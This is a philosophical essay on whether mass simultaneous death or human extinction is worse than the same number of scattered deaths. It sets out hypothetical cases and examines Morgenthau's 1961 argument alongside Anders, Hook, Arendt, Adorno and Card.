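# Is mass simultaneous death worse than the number of people it kills?

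## What the question asks and what has to be held fixed

Moral philosophers disagree about whether the deaths of many people at once are worse than the same number of deaths scattered over years. People usually compare disasters by death toll, which counts how many die but not how or when. By that measure, a bomb that kills a million people in an afternoon and a disease that kills a million over a decade are equally bad. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who argued in 1961 that nuclear war would destroy the meaning of its victims' deaths, thought the measure was incomplete. Other writers defend it, or think the missing factor is the generations who would never live.

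The answer affects how much effort to spend on each danger. Analysts often compare risks by expected fatalities, which they get by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance that 8 billion people die then counts the same as 8 million certain deaths. If it is worse for people to die together, expected fatalities understate how bad the risk to everyone is, and we would want to know by how much.

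### Five cases

In a hypothetical Ordinary Century, the roughly 8 billion people now alive die of the usual causes over the next hundred years or so, while births continue. On the Last Day, a single cause kills all 8 billion within twenty-four hours. The Sudden Million are a million people who also die within a day, but the rest of the world lives on and remembers them. The Slow Million die one by one over ten years. In the Childless Ending, people everywhere stop having children and live out their lives in peace. Nobody dies early, and the last person dies about a century from now.

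| Case | Deaths | Period | Single cause | Survivors | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Century | about 8 billion | a century | no | yes | yes |
| Last Day | about 8 billion | one day | yes | none | none |
| Sudden Million | 1 million | one day | yes | about 8 billion | yes |
| Slow Million | 1 million | ten years | no | about 8 billion | yes |
| Childless Ending | about 8 billion | a century | no | fewer each year, then none | none |

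The Ordinary Century is what is happening now. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 172,600 a day, in a population of 8.2 billion. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which draws on United Nations projections, gives 170,463 deaths a day for 2024 and 122.9 million a year by 2100. If the annual figure climbs steadily between those dates, 8.2 billion people will have died by about 2110, the same toll as the Last Day, without any catastrophe.

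Some of those deaths will be of people not yet born, which is why the Ordinary Century counts only people now alive. If it also counted people born later, a world that continues would always contain more deaths than a world that stops. Anyone who wanted only to minimize the number of deaths, whenever they occur, would then have to prefer the Last Day, and hardly anyone does. So even people who say they go by the numbers must care about something besides the number of deaths. The obvious candidate is that the victims of the Last Day die too soon.

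The Slow Million die at a rate of about 274 a day, which adds less than 0.2 percent to the world's daily deaths. The Sudden Million raise the number of deaths on the day they die to almost seven times the usual figure.

### Five features and the pairs that separate them

"Mass simultaneous death" covers the number of deaths, their timing, their common cause, the absence of survivors and the loss of the future. The Last Day differs from the Ordinary Century in all of these except the number of deaths, so someone who finds the Last Day worse still has to say which of the other differences make it worse.

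The Sudden Million and the Slow Million are a natural test of whether timing matters, since the toll is the same and the world goes on in both cases. But as described, they also differ in cause, because the Slow Million might die of a thousand unrelated accidents and illnesses. We can isolate timing by supposing that one contaminated medicine kills the Slow Million, a few hundred a day for ten years. Supposing instead that a million unrelated deaths happen to fall on one date would isolate common cause. The victims' ages and suffering must also be the same in each version, and the sudden deaths must not wreck hospitals or food supplies and so kill more people later. Real disasters seldom meet these conditions, and much of what seems bad about suddenness may be this kind of indirect damage.

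Loss of the future is easier to isolate. In the Ordinary Century and the Childless Ending, the same people die at the same ages of the same causes, and almost the only difference is whether anyone comes after them. (A minor difference is that the last few people in the Childless Ending die with nobody to remember them.) If the Childless Ending is worse, the main reason must be the missing generations. It matters that the ending is voluntary. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a world in which mass sterilisation leaves everyone childless and most people rather unhappy about it, though life goes on. A judgment about that world could rest on either the frustration of the living or the loss of their successors.

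The Last Day and the Sudden Million are hard to compare because they differ in the number of deaths, the survivors and the future. In *The Ethics of Human Extinction*, Torres (2023) holds the number of deaths fixed. A sudden disaster kills exactly 10 billion people in each of two worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion, so a billion people survive in the first and humanity goes extinct in the second. Torres then supposes that a homicidal maniac caused both disasters and asks whether he did anything extra-wrong in the world where he killed everyone.

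Even this does not separate the existence of survivors from the existence of a future. That is a serious limitation here, because Morgenthau is concerned with people who might remember the dead, while a longtermist is concerned with people who might live later. Two further variants on the Last Day separate them. In the first, a few thousand people survive but cannot have children, so there are mourners for some decades and then no one. In the second, nobody survives, but machines later raise children from stored embryos, so there is a long future, but nobody in it ever knew the dead. Someone who cares only about the future will think the first is hardly better than the Last Day and the second is enormously better. Someone who cares about remembrance by people who knew the dead will rank the two variants the other way round.

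The loss of the future also needs to be divided. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) separates the welfare that later people would have enjoyed from the projects that humanity would leave incomplete, with science as the main example. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness but still felt that it would be a shame for humanity's story to break off. Both losses occur in the Childless Ending, but one can regret the unfinished projects without regretting the lost welfare.

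### What a death takes from the person who dies

The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because good and bad lie in sensation and the dead have none. If he was right, a painless and unforeseen Last Day would be bad for nobody. Most philosophers who resist this conclusion appeal to the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for a person because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. It needs no suffering and no state of being dead that feels like anything. It needs a comparison:

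harm of a death = the person's lifetime welfare had they not died then − their actual lifetime welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Death* (2002) gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. To put rough numbers on it, suppose each good year is worth one unit and each bad year minus one. Her death then deprives her of 20 units. If she would instead have had 25 bad years and then five good ones, she avoids a net loss of 20 units by dying, and her death is on balance good for her.

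The formula has no term for how many other people die on the same day. It does have a term for years of life lost, so comparing events by death toll alone can mislead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. The 8.2 billion people who die on the Last Day therefore lose some 330 billion years of life that they would have lived in the Ordinary Century. That loss is reason enough to judge the Last Day far worse, without any theory of simultaneity. The dispute is over whether the Last Day is also worse in some way that the lost years don't account for.

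Applying the formula to the Last Day means comparing Hilda's actual life with the life she would have had if the catastrophe had not happened to anyone, because the catastrophe is what deprives her. Comparing it with a life in which she alone escaped leads to an absurd result. She would have lived on in an empty world, quite possibly in misery, so her death might look like no great loss to her, and the same reasoning would apply to each of the other 8 billion people.

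The account also depends on what one believes about welfare. If only pleasant experience is good for a person, what happens to others after Hilda's death cannot matter to her. But some philosophers think it is good for us when our desires come true, even if we never learn of it. On that view, a mother who dies among the Sudden Million, and whose wish that her daughter should flourish comes true, has lost less than a mother who dies on the Last Day together with her daughter. What looked like a difference in meaning is then also a difference in how much the victims lose.

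### For whom extinction could be worse

All this concerns people who have lives to lose, but how bad the Childless Ending is depends on whether it matters that future people are never born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the intuition to Derek Parfit's phrase "what is bad must be bad for someone" and to Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, applies it to a single family: other things equal, a world in which the family has no third child is exactly as good as one in which it does. If that holds for every family, the Childless Ending is no worse than the Ordinary Century.

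On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse because it contains less good, even if no particular person is worse off. The best-known version is the total theory, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, whoever they turn out to be. On this theory, the Childless Ending is an enormous loss if future lives would be good on the whole.

Strict person-affecting views and the total theory both face serious objections, so neither can safely be assumed. Suppose we use up the world's resources and so lower the quality of life two centuries from now. Our policy will also have changed who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people who live badly then would not have existed under a more careful policy. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone we have made worse off, and therefore hard to explain on strict person-affecting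 views what was wrong with the policy. The total theory explains this easily, but it also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

People's answers to Bostrom's comparison of ordinary mortality with sudden universal death reflect which of these views they hold. Some warn that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since ageing and disease will kill us all. His reply depends on a person-affecting perspective, which he adopts for the sake of argument. For people now alive, the Ordinary Century and the Last Day differ only in when they die. From an impersonal perspective, it also matters that only the Last Day ends the human race.

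Torres draws the same distinction, between going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct, the lasting state in which no humans exist. Many people similarly dread dying but are untroubled by being dead. The Last Day and the Childless Ending both finish with no humans, but people die before their time only on the Last Day, so comparing the two shows how much of the badness lies in the process. Torres argues that nothing about being extinct is bad, because nobody would be there to suffer it. But a dead person is not there to suffer either, and on the deprivation account death still harms them. The relevant difference is that Hilda had a life, which was shorter than it might have been, whereas someone who never exists has no life to compare with anything. Some philosophers think being extinct would be better than carrying on, because it would end suffering, though nearly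 all of them abhor the violent ways of bringing it about.

Whether humanity has successors also has to stay fixed. *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into another species or by giving way to intelligent machines, and some people would not call that the end of humanity. There are no successors of any kind in either the Last Day or the Childless Ending.

### A worse outcome, a worse wrong, a different meaning

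Suppose an asteroid causes the Last Day in one version and a murderer causes it in another, with the same deaths and the same empty world afterwards. The two outcomes are equally bad, but only the murderer has done wrong. It is therefore one claim that mass simultaneous death is a worse outcome than the number of deaths alone would make it, and another that causing it is a worse wrong, so an argument for one may not support the other.

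In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, and so thinks an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, only the physical and psychological harms to existing people can make extinction wrong, because only existing people are in a position to object. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) note that Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both deny that people can have an interest in being brought into existence, but still think it wrong, on other grounds, to cause extinction or fail to prevent it. Someone could accept all these claims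 about wrongness and still believe that a world without people would be worse.

A claim about meaning is different again. Here, the meaning of a death is its place in a story of choice, achievement or remembrance, for the person who dies or for others. If a scientist with a vaccine half tested dies among the Sudden Million, her colleagues may finish the work, and if they do, people will say that she died working on something that succeeded. On the Last Day, no colleagues or patients are left. She dies at the same age and loses the same years in both cases, but her death has a place in a continuing story only in the first. It takes a further argument to show whether that makes the Last Day worse, for her or for anyone.

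There are three competing answers. Morgenthau holds that a catastrophe which leaves nobody to remember the dead or carry on their work makes their deaths meaningless, and is therefore worse than its death toll. The second answer is that a catastrophe is exactly as bad as the losses of the people who suffer it, however many others die with them. The third is that extinction is far worse than the deaths of almost everyone, because it prevents humanity from having a future. Parfit made this answer famous by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody.

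## Morgenthau's argument that nuclear death destroys meaning

Morgenthau set out his answer in "Death in the Nuclear Age", a short essay in the magazine *Commentary* in September 1961. Little in his career pointed towards it. A refugee from Nazi Germany in America, he had become a leading theorist of political realism, which explains relations between states by interest and power, through his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948). *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) recounts that through the 1950s he urged the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb and considered how the country might fight a limited nuclear war. At the time, he thought nuclear weapons only increased the amount of destruction that states could inflict. By the 1960s he believed that they could only be instruments of suicide and genocide, and that only a world government could remove the danger.

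In the passages of his essay that Michael Krepon reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018), Morgenthau complains that people still treat nuclear death as "a quantitative extension of the mass destruction of the past". He thinks it transforms the meaning of their existence.

### What Jaspers and Anders had already argued

Morgenthau owed much to *The Future of Mankind* (1958) by the German philosopher Karl Jaspers. He reviewed the book a few months before his own essay came out, and Bousquet thinks it likely that reading it changed Morgenthau's mind about the bomb. Jaspers believed that humanity would probably destroy itself unless it abolished war, but he opposed surrendering to totalitarian rule to escape the bomb. He thought that freedom makes a life human, and that people exercise it most fully when they risk or give up their lives for something beyond survival. Totalitarian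 rule would abolish freedom, so a humanity that surrendered to it would save its life but lose what made that life worth having. Jaspers gave the bomb and totalitarian rule equal weight as dangers, and held that people may stake all life, not only their own, "for the sake of the life that is worth living".

Morgenthau accepted that a freely chosen death can be meaningful, but denied that anyone could die such a death in a nuclear war. Jaspers could imagine humanity dying for a worthy cause, but Morgenthau thought that if everybody died, nobody would be left to benefit from the cause or to honour the dead.

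Günther Anders had published that thought about survivors five years earlier, in his 1956 essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*. The essay divided history into three periods. In the first, all men are mortal; since the extermination camps, all men are exterminable; and since the hydrogen bomb, mankind as a whole is exterminable. Anders argued that before the bomb, each person died inside a larger human world. Nobody called that world immortal, but nobody worried about its death, and fame made sense only inside it. If mankind perished and left no memory in any being, every struggle, love and sacrifice would have been in vain. The past would die a second time, because nothing would distinguish what had been from what had never been.

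That last step needs more argument. Socrates drank the hemlock, and that would remain true even in an empty universe. Extinction would leave nobody to know or care about it. Anders needs the further claim that a past that matters to nobody is no better than no past, but he only asserts it.

### The argument in steps

Morgenthau's essay is closer to a lament than a proof. The political theorist Alison McQueen has suggested, by Bousquet's account, that he wanted to frighten his readers out of their complacency. Still, one can lay out the steps:

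1. People can give their deaths meaning in three ways: by believing in another life, by choosing death, or by leaving behind works and people who remember them.
2. Modern secular societies have lost the belief in another life.
3. Death for a cause has meaning only if an identifiable individual chose it over life.
4. Nuclear war kills people by the million without any choice of theirs.
5. People live on through works and remembrance only if a society survives to keep them.
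6. Nuclear war destroys that society.
7. Therefore the victims of a nuclear war die without meaning.
8. What we make of life depends on what we make of death, so their lives lose their meaning too.

Choosing death includes suicide, which Morgenthau counted as a partial triumph over death, but his main examples are the sacrifices of Socrates, Jesus, and Leonidas at Thermopylae. Remembrance includes a place in the memory of a whole culture, which few people gain. Most can hope only that their relatives and near descendants will remember them, and that they will have some anonymous share in what their civilisation achieves.

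These steps do not show that nuclear war is worse than its death toll. Morgenthau claims that nuclear death differs in kind from other deaths, but deaths can differ in kind without one being worse than the other. The argument also needs the premise that, other things equal, dying without meaning is worse than dying with it. Most people would probably grant that premise, but neither it nor the rest of Morgenthau's argument establishes how much worse. A planner could accept every step and still think that the meaning of a death is worth an extra afternoon of life, or half a lifetime.

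Morgenthau also leaves it unclear whether "meaning" is a fact about the victims' deaths or a consolation for people who are still alive. Belief in another life consoles a believer whether or not the belief is true. If meaning is consolation, the threat of nuclear war harms everyone who takes it seriously, even if no war ever comes. A Last Day that nobody foresaw would then take no consolation from anyone. Samuel Scheffler later built a theory on what the living lose when they expect no one to outlive them. Morgenthau moves between the two ideas, but only a fact about the victims' deaths could make the event itself worse than its death toll.

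### Patroclus and Hector

Morgenthau's best-known illustration comes from the *Iliad*. Patroclus puts on the armour of his friend Achilles to drive the Trojans back from the Greek ships, and Hector kills him. Achilles kills Hector in revenge. Hector's father, Priam, begs for the body and mourns his son. Morgenthau imagines that Patroclus, Hector and everyone who could remember them had instead died at the same moment. Achilles would not be there to avenge Patroclus, nor Priam to mourn Hector. Patroclus and Hector would have died "not like men but like beasts", and people would remember how many had died, not how any one man had died.

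Morgenthau's Troy example leaves unclear who survives to remember the number of dead. If both armies and the whole city perish while the rest of the world lives on, travellers might hear that a hundred thousand people had died at Troy and never learn a single name. The same would happen when any town dies together with everyone who knew its people, so on this reading the example has nothing to do with extinction. If the whole world perishes, nobody remembers even the number. The story makes better sense if outsiders survive, but Morgenthau's larger conclusion, that nuclear war makes society and history impossible, requires that they don't.

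The example also shows why he cares that the deaths are simultaneous. If Priam outlives Hector by ten years and then everyone dies, Hector has been mourned. When everyone dies at once, nobody has time to mourn anyone else. But simultaneous deaths deprive the dead of mourners only if their friends and relations are also among the dead. If the Sudden Million are scattered across the world, nearly all of them will leave families behind. If they are the whole population of one city, many will leave nobody who knew them well.

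Morgenthau counts what mourners give to the dead but not how much the mourners suffer. Priam may honour Hector by mourning him, but he is in agony as he does it. When a whole family dies together, nobody in it has to grieve, and many parents would find some comfort in that. Someone who counted the mourners' suffering as well might find the Last Day, in this one respect, less bad per death than the Sudden Million.

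Finally, both heroes still had a choice. Patroclus knew the risk when he put on the armour, and that would be true even if his friends had died at the same moment. But their deaths would have defeated his purpose, which was to save the ships and the men who needed them. Choosing to die for other people makes little sense unless some of them live, so choice and remembrance are less separate than the numbered steps make them appear.

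### Losing individuality and losing posterity

Morgenthau conflates two complaints about nuclear war, that its victims lose their individuality and that they lose their posterity. The complaint about individuality rests on premises 3 and 4, which concern choice, so it does not depend on human extinction. The people who died at Hiroshima had no more choice than the people of the Last Day, and the survival of others did not change that.

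However, most ordinary deaths are also unchosen. A man who dies of a stroke in the Ordinary Century did not choose death for the sake of a cause. If his death lacks the kind of meaning Leonidas's death had, dying on the Last Day instead would not deprive him of it. Morgenthau could answer that ordinary dying at least leaves room for choice. People refuse treatment, make peace with a brother, or decide to die at home. A flash of heat leaves no time for any of this, but the same is true of a car crash. The opportunity is lost because death comes quickly, not because many others die.

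"Individuality" can also refer to how others see the dead. Anders thought that each death was so distinct that we cannot really add deaths together, and that the plural "deaths" was absurd. He also observed that we can mourn one victim but not a million, which he attributed to the limits of human feeling. But a stranger's inability to picture a million people doesn't make any of them less of an individual. His remark about adding, if taken literally, would also harm Morgenthau's case, because there would be no total for mass death to be worse than.

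The complaint about posterity rests on premises 5 and 6, and it requires extinction, or a collapse so complete that the survivors keep no records and honour no one. If people need only to be mourned by somebody who knew them, everyone in the Childless Ending except the last few has what they need. But if a death keeps its meaning only as long as civilisation lasts, the Childless Ending eventually takes as much from its victims as the Last Day does. It also takes the meaning from the deaths of Leonidas and Socrates, as Anders saw when he wrote of the past dying a second time. On this stronger version, extinction destroys meaning, and it makes little difference whether the last people die together.

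| Case | Chance to choose how one dies | Mourners who knew the dead | A society that keeps their works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Day | lost for most | none | none |
| Sudden Million, all in one city | lost for most | few | yes |
| Sudden Million, scattered | lost for most | yes | yes |
| Slow Million | depends on the cause | yes | yes |
| Childless Ending | as in ordinary life | yes, except for the last few | until the last person dies |

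The argument may feel strongest in the Last Day because it is the only one of these cases with a loss in every column. But the scattered Sudden Million lose only their choice, and the people of the Childless Ending lose little besides the society that would have kept their works. Only the large-scale loss of mourners depends on people dying together, and in these cases it always comes with the loss of choice.

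Someone who believes in another life will reject premise 2, at least for themselves. They think their death has a place in a story that continues elsewhere, and if they believe that God remembers everyone, they also expect to be remembered. Nuclear war could still take away their choice, their mourners and their works, but it would not follow that their death was meaningless. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) wrote that no issue in any past conflict would have been worth a nuclear war, except perhaps to people who generally believed in immortality, and he thought that such a general belief no longer existed. A believer therefore has less reason than an atheist to think universal death is the worst thing that could happen, although they may have firmer reasons to think that causing it is a sin.

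### Whether a good death needs survivors

Irving Kristol (1958) raised one objection in *The Question of the Bomb*, three years before Morgenthau's essay. He mocked the idea that people killed by the bomb will be "more dead" than the soldiers of earlier wars. Those soldiers, he wrote, would have been no more dead if a natural catastrophe had destroyed all living creatures ten minutes after they died. He thought the moral question was whether the values we die for are worth dying for. In his view, that question was as old as the Greek city-states, whose armies often slaughtered the men of a defeated city and enslaved the women and children, and the bomb merely made everyone face it at once.

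Morgenthau never claimed that the victims would be more dead, so the joke does not refute him, but Kristol's ten minutes are still a good test of his argument. Suppose a soldier dies holding a bridge so that his town can escape, and ten minutes later the catastrophe kills the town and everyone else. His choice and his courage are unchanged, but he has given the town ten more minutes instead of saving it. If we think this spoils something about his death, we agree with Morgenthau that later events can affect what a death means. Anyone who thinks the death remains as fine as it was has identified a kind of meaning that extinction cannot destroy.

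*Worldview*, a journal of ethics and foreign affairs, replied to Kristol within weeks. Its editorial *The Quick and the Dead* argued that a man may choose death for himself only for the sake of life for others. It follows that no one can sacrifice himself by taking part in the suicide of the human race, and that the old choice between liberty and death no longer makes sense. This argument fits the soldier at the bridge but not Socrates, who died because he would not abandon his principles. His refusal would have been just as principled if the world had been ending that day.

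The dispute peaked in the winter of 1962, when *Partisan Review* printed *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium by fifteen writers (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962). Morgenthau was one of them, though his contribution opened with the division of Germany rather than with death (Morgenthau, 1962). The philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) challenged the claim that it is senseless to die fighting for an ideal unless there will be survivors. He did not attribute the claim to Morgenthau, but the two men had disagreed in print before. *Science, Technology, and Death in the Nuclear Age* (Russell, 1991) cites an exchange in *Commentary* in October 1961, a month after Morgenthau's essay, to which both contributed.

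Hook called the view that right and wrong mean nothing without survivors a "monstrous doctrine." He wrote that one might as well say people may behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats once a ship is certain to go down with all hands. He added that, as a matter of psychology, people have given their lives resisting great evils with no guarantee that anyone would survive, on earth or in heaven. His example was the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto, whose desperate resistance he thought noble.

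This seems right as a defence of morality. On the Last Day it would still be better to comfort a frightened child than to rob her. But Morgenthau's claim is about the meaning of deaths, so he could accept everything said about the lifeboats. The example does weaken his argument in another way. If a person can behave well or badly in the last hour of the world, and if behaving well is one way to give one's death a place in a story of choice, then that death has some meaning even without posterity. Premise 5 would still hold for remembrance, but the meaning that comes from choice would no longer depend on who came afterwards.

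Wrong gave the best answer to the Warsaw example, and it does not rely on survivors. He wrote that communities that fought on in the face of certain death were at least part of a human encounter, in which the victims met their killers' cruelty with bravery. Courage has nothing to do with the mechanical destruction of millions of people in a few seconds, because nobody in the path of the blast is facing anyone. This answer preserves Morgenthau's point about individuality, but makes it depend on the speed and machinery of the killing. The point would then apply to a single person killed without warning by a missile, but not to a world that died slowly enough for people to look after each other.

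The novelist Mary McCarthy was closer to Morgenthau. She wrote that a nation waiting in bomb shelters could not claim to be dying for liberty, because its people would have had no real choice. She preferred life under Communism, where a dissident might at least do something to deserve being shot, and so die with some meaning. But she thought a death could have meaning even if the person had not chosen it. Most of the conscripts and bombed civilians of the Second World War did not intend to die for liberty, but their deaths served a purpose, because the Nazis fell and the concentration camps closed. In a nuclear exchange, she thought, people would die out of "inert necessity", as one link in a chain reaction sets off the next.

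Her civilians are a problem for premise 1. They did not choose to die and most did not become famous, but their deaths still had a place in a story because of what came of them. If that is enough to give a death meaning, Morgenthau's list of ways to do so is incomplete. But adding this way strengthens his case about extinction, since a purpose like the end of the camps requires people who benefit. It also fits the scientist with the half-tested vaccine, whose colleagues can make her work succeed only if they are alive.

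However, survivors alone are not enough to give a death meaning. Hook asked why anyone should have died fighting Hitler if they could have foreseen that those who lived on would surrender to another tyrant. On that view, a death for a cause can lose its point even if billions of people survive. It keeps its point only if later people still care about the cause, and a death toll of any size doesn't measure that.

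Hannah Arendt (1962) shifted the argument from the people who die to the people who decide. She wrote that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the human species for the same ends. Part of the difference is consent, since Leonidas could give his own life, but a government that risks the species also risks the lives of children and foreigners who never agreed to it. The purpose is also defeated if the species dies, because no posterity is left to be free. Her point is a strong argument about what a government may do, but it does not show that the deaths themselves would be worse than others.

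Arendt also suspected that people who said "better dead than red" privately assumed that civilisation would survive. Hook had made that assumption openly, and thought it sheer dogmatism to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. He had some grounds for saying so in 1962, since Bousquet notes that the arsenals did not make it realistically possible for humanity to destroy itself until the middle of that decade. If premise 6 is false of an actual war, some posterity survives the victims, and only the complaint about individuality applies to them in full.

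### Most people are forgotten anyway

A woman's ten-year-old grandchild may remember her for seventy or eighty years after she dies. After that, unless she was famous or kept a diary, no one alive will know much about her beyond her name and when she was born and died. The Last Day would take this kind of remembrance from most people, which is a real but limited loss. It's hard to believe that being occasionally thought of for eighty years makes the difference between dying like a man and dying like a beast. It also seems wrong to say that someone who dies today without friends or family has died like a beast.

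Fame does not solve the problem either. Anders admitted that immortality among mortals had never been secure. He compared the famous to passengers with the highest reputation aboard a ship that no one on land knows exists, and that will sink sooner or later. If a death needs an everlasting audience to be meaningful, no death has ever had meaning, and the bomb has no such meaning to destroy.

Morgenthau's best defence is the anonymous share in civilisation that he grants to ordinary people. A teacher whose pupils have forgotten her may still have taught them to read, and they may teach others. This contribution continues after she is forgotten, so the Last Day takes away much more than eighty years of memories. But this defence changes his argument, because the loss now depends on the fate of her work rather than on whether anyone remembers her. She would suffer the same loss in the Childless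 Ending, where no one dies early and many people attend her funeral.

### Starting from the deaths of others

Bousquet mainly objects that Morgenthau and the thinkers around him start by picturing one person facing his own death and asking what could console him. As a result, they treat even universal death as a problem about each individual's legacy. Bousquet thinks this approach comes naturally to existentialists, philosophers concerned above all with how individuals face their own death and use their freedom. He finds some of the same focus on the individual even in Anders, who attacked existentialism for its extreme individualism.

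As an alternative, Bousquet turns to the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Levinas argued that no one experiences their own death, since by the time it comes they are gone. We know about death only from the deaths of other people. We experience those deaths first as a demand on us, because we are responsible for other people, whether they are friends or enemies. Bousquet argues that, on this view, the threat of extinction should make us think about our responsibility to others before we worry that our own deaths will be meaningless.

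Morgenthau asks what Hector loses if Priam is not there to mourn him. Levinas would have us ask instead what Priam owes to Hector, and what Achilles owes to the man he is about to kill. This is a fair objection to the tone of Morgenthau's essay, which discusses immortality more than the people who would burn. But his argument can meet part of the objection if it starts from the deaths of others. People owe one another mourning and burial, and one of the bad things about the Last Day is that nobody could provide them.

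It does not keep Morgenthau's claim about quality and quantity. If each of us is responsible for the deaths of others, that responsibility applies fully when even one person dies. That responsibility gives us an overwhelming reason to prevent the Last Day, and the same reason to prevent the death of each of the Slow Million.

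## Death camps and genocide: losing one's own death and one's community

Morgenthau was thinking of a future war that would leave nobody to mourn the dead. Other writers believed that people had already died without meaning in the Nazi and Soviet camps, although more than two billion people outlived them and many learned what had happened. If these writers are right, a death can lose its meaning even when humanity is nowhere near its end, and the cause must be something other than a lack of survivors.

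### How the camps made death anonymous

Hannah Arendt gave the best-known account in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), more than a decade before she wrote about nuclear war. She describes three steps by which totalitarian regimes turned prisoners into "living corpses". First they destroyed the juridical person, someone whom the law treats according to what he has done. Most prisoners had done nothing that they or their guards could connect with their arrest. Next the regimes destroyed the moral person, who can choose right over wrong. The Nazis made a Greek mother choose which of her three children they would kill. Finally the regimes attacked individuality by packing people naked into cattle cars, shaving their heads and torturing them until most could do nothing but react.

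Destroying the moral person included making martyrdom impossible. Arendt quotes David Rousset, a French survivor of Buchenwald, who saw a protest at the point of death as an attempt to act beyond it. Such a protest needs an audience, and "when no witnesses are left, there can be no testimony". Relatives could not make up for the missing audience, because the regimes also forbade grief. Arendt writes that in the Soviet Union a woman would sue for divorce as soon as the police arrested her husband, to save her children's lives.

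Arendt, like Morgenthau, used Hector as an example. She wrote that Western societies had always allowed people to remember a slain enemy, and that even Achilles set out for Hector's funeral. (In the *Iliad*, Achilles doesn't attend, but he returns the body and holds off the fighting while Troy mourns.) In Morgenthau's version, Hector goes unmourned because Priam is dead too. Under the conditions Arendt described, Priam would be alive, but he wouldn't know whether his son was dead, and asking would endanger the rest of his family.

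Hannah Arendt concluded that by making death anonymous, the camps "took away the individual's own death". In Partisan Review (1948), she wrote that they had robbed death of the meaning it could always have had before. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she changed this to its meaning "as the end of a fulfilled life". The earlier wording is easier to defend. Many people everywhere die before their lives are fulfilled, so the camps could not have taken that kind of death from all their prisoners. But almost anyone outside the camps could hope that somebody would hear of their death, bury them and grieve openly.

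Arendt's 1948 essay *The Concentration Camps* also explains why she thought this worse than murder, which she called "a limited evil". A murderer leaves a corpse. He may hide his own identity, but he doesn't wipe out the memory and grief of the people who loved his victim.

This argument doesn't require many deaths, or deaths that happen together. A regime that arrests one man at night and frightens his wife into never mentioning him has taken his death from him in Arendt's sense. Unlike her prisoners, the scattered Sudden Million keep their own deaths, because their families can bury and mourn them.

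### Dying as a specimen

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who spent most of the Nazi years in exile, wrote in *Negative Dialectics* (1966) that people in the camps no longer died as individuals but as specimens, interchangeable examples of a kind. Officials murdered people by category, so nothing a victim had done or believed had any bearing on her death. Adorno inferred that death could no longer fit into the course of the life it ended, and he thought this must also affect how people die outside the camps.

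This accurately describes how the killers treated people, but it is false of the people themselves. A woman whom the SS had registered as a number still died as herself, perhaps in fear for her own children. Adorno's demand that we never let Auschwitz happen again relies on this, because he grounds it in our horror at the physical pain of individuals.

Adorno was also less sure than Arendt that there had been something good to lose. People once found death bearable because it seemed to complete a rounded life. He suspected that this idea only glorified the weariness of old people whose lives of toil had left them too weak to resist death. He also believed that modern society already treats everyone as replaceable. These doubts are in tension with his claim that the administrative murder of millions had turned a difference of quantity into one of quality, since they make the camps look like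 an extreme case of something familiar.

In *Spirit in Ashes* (1985), the American philosopher Edith Wyschogrod treats Hiroshima and Auschwitz as parts of one "death-event". Rosenberg and Sleeper, in their review of the book, *The Changed World of Man-Made Mass Death*, explain that this event has three components: killing with weapons of mass destruction, deliberate famine and deportation, and "death worlds" whose inhabitants live as if they were already dead. Wyschogrod argues that the death-event has made obsolete the old ideal that the measure of a good life is a good death, which a person can face without fearing that their life has been a moral failure.

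This goes too far, because people still die such deaths in hospices every day. Grouping Hiroshima with Auschwitz also hides the difference that mattered to Arendt. The people of Hiroshima had been leading their own lives until 8:15 on the morning of the bombing, and no one had set out to erase their names.

Wyschogrod also argues that mass killers need a "sorting myth", a story about race or ideology that marks some people as expendable. If an asteroid causes the Last Day, nobody is marked in this way. People would keep their names, and with some warning they could spend their last hours with their families. In these respects, each of them would lose less than a prisoner at Auschwitz did, even though nobody would survive to remember them.

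### Social death

In *Genocide and Social Death*, Card (2003) begins by asking why the law should recognise genocide when murdering civilians was already a war crime or a crime against humanity. She answers that genocide does a further harm to each victim by destroying "social vitality", the relationships among contemporaries and between generations that give people an identity and their lives a meaning. She calls the loss of those relationships "social death", a term from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery, which described people born without any recognised tie even to their own parents.

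Card thinks choices and talents get their meaning from a community. When killers destroy the community, the survivors can no longer carry on its traditions. The dying lose the rituals and company that can make dying bearable and even give a death meaning. But people can also destroy a community without killing anyone. The 1948 United Nations convention counts preventing births within a group, or transferring its children to another group, as genocide when the intention is to destroy the group.

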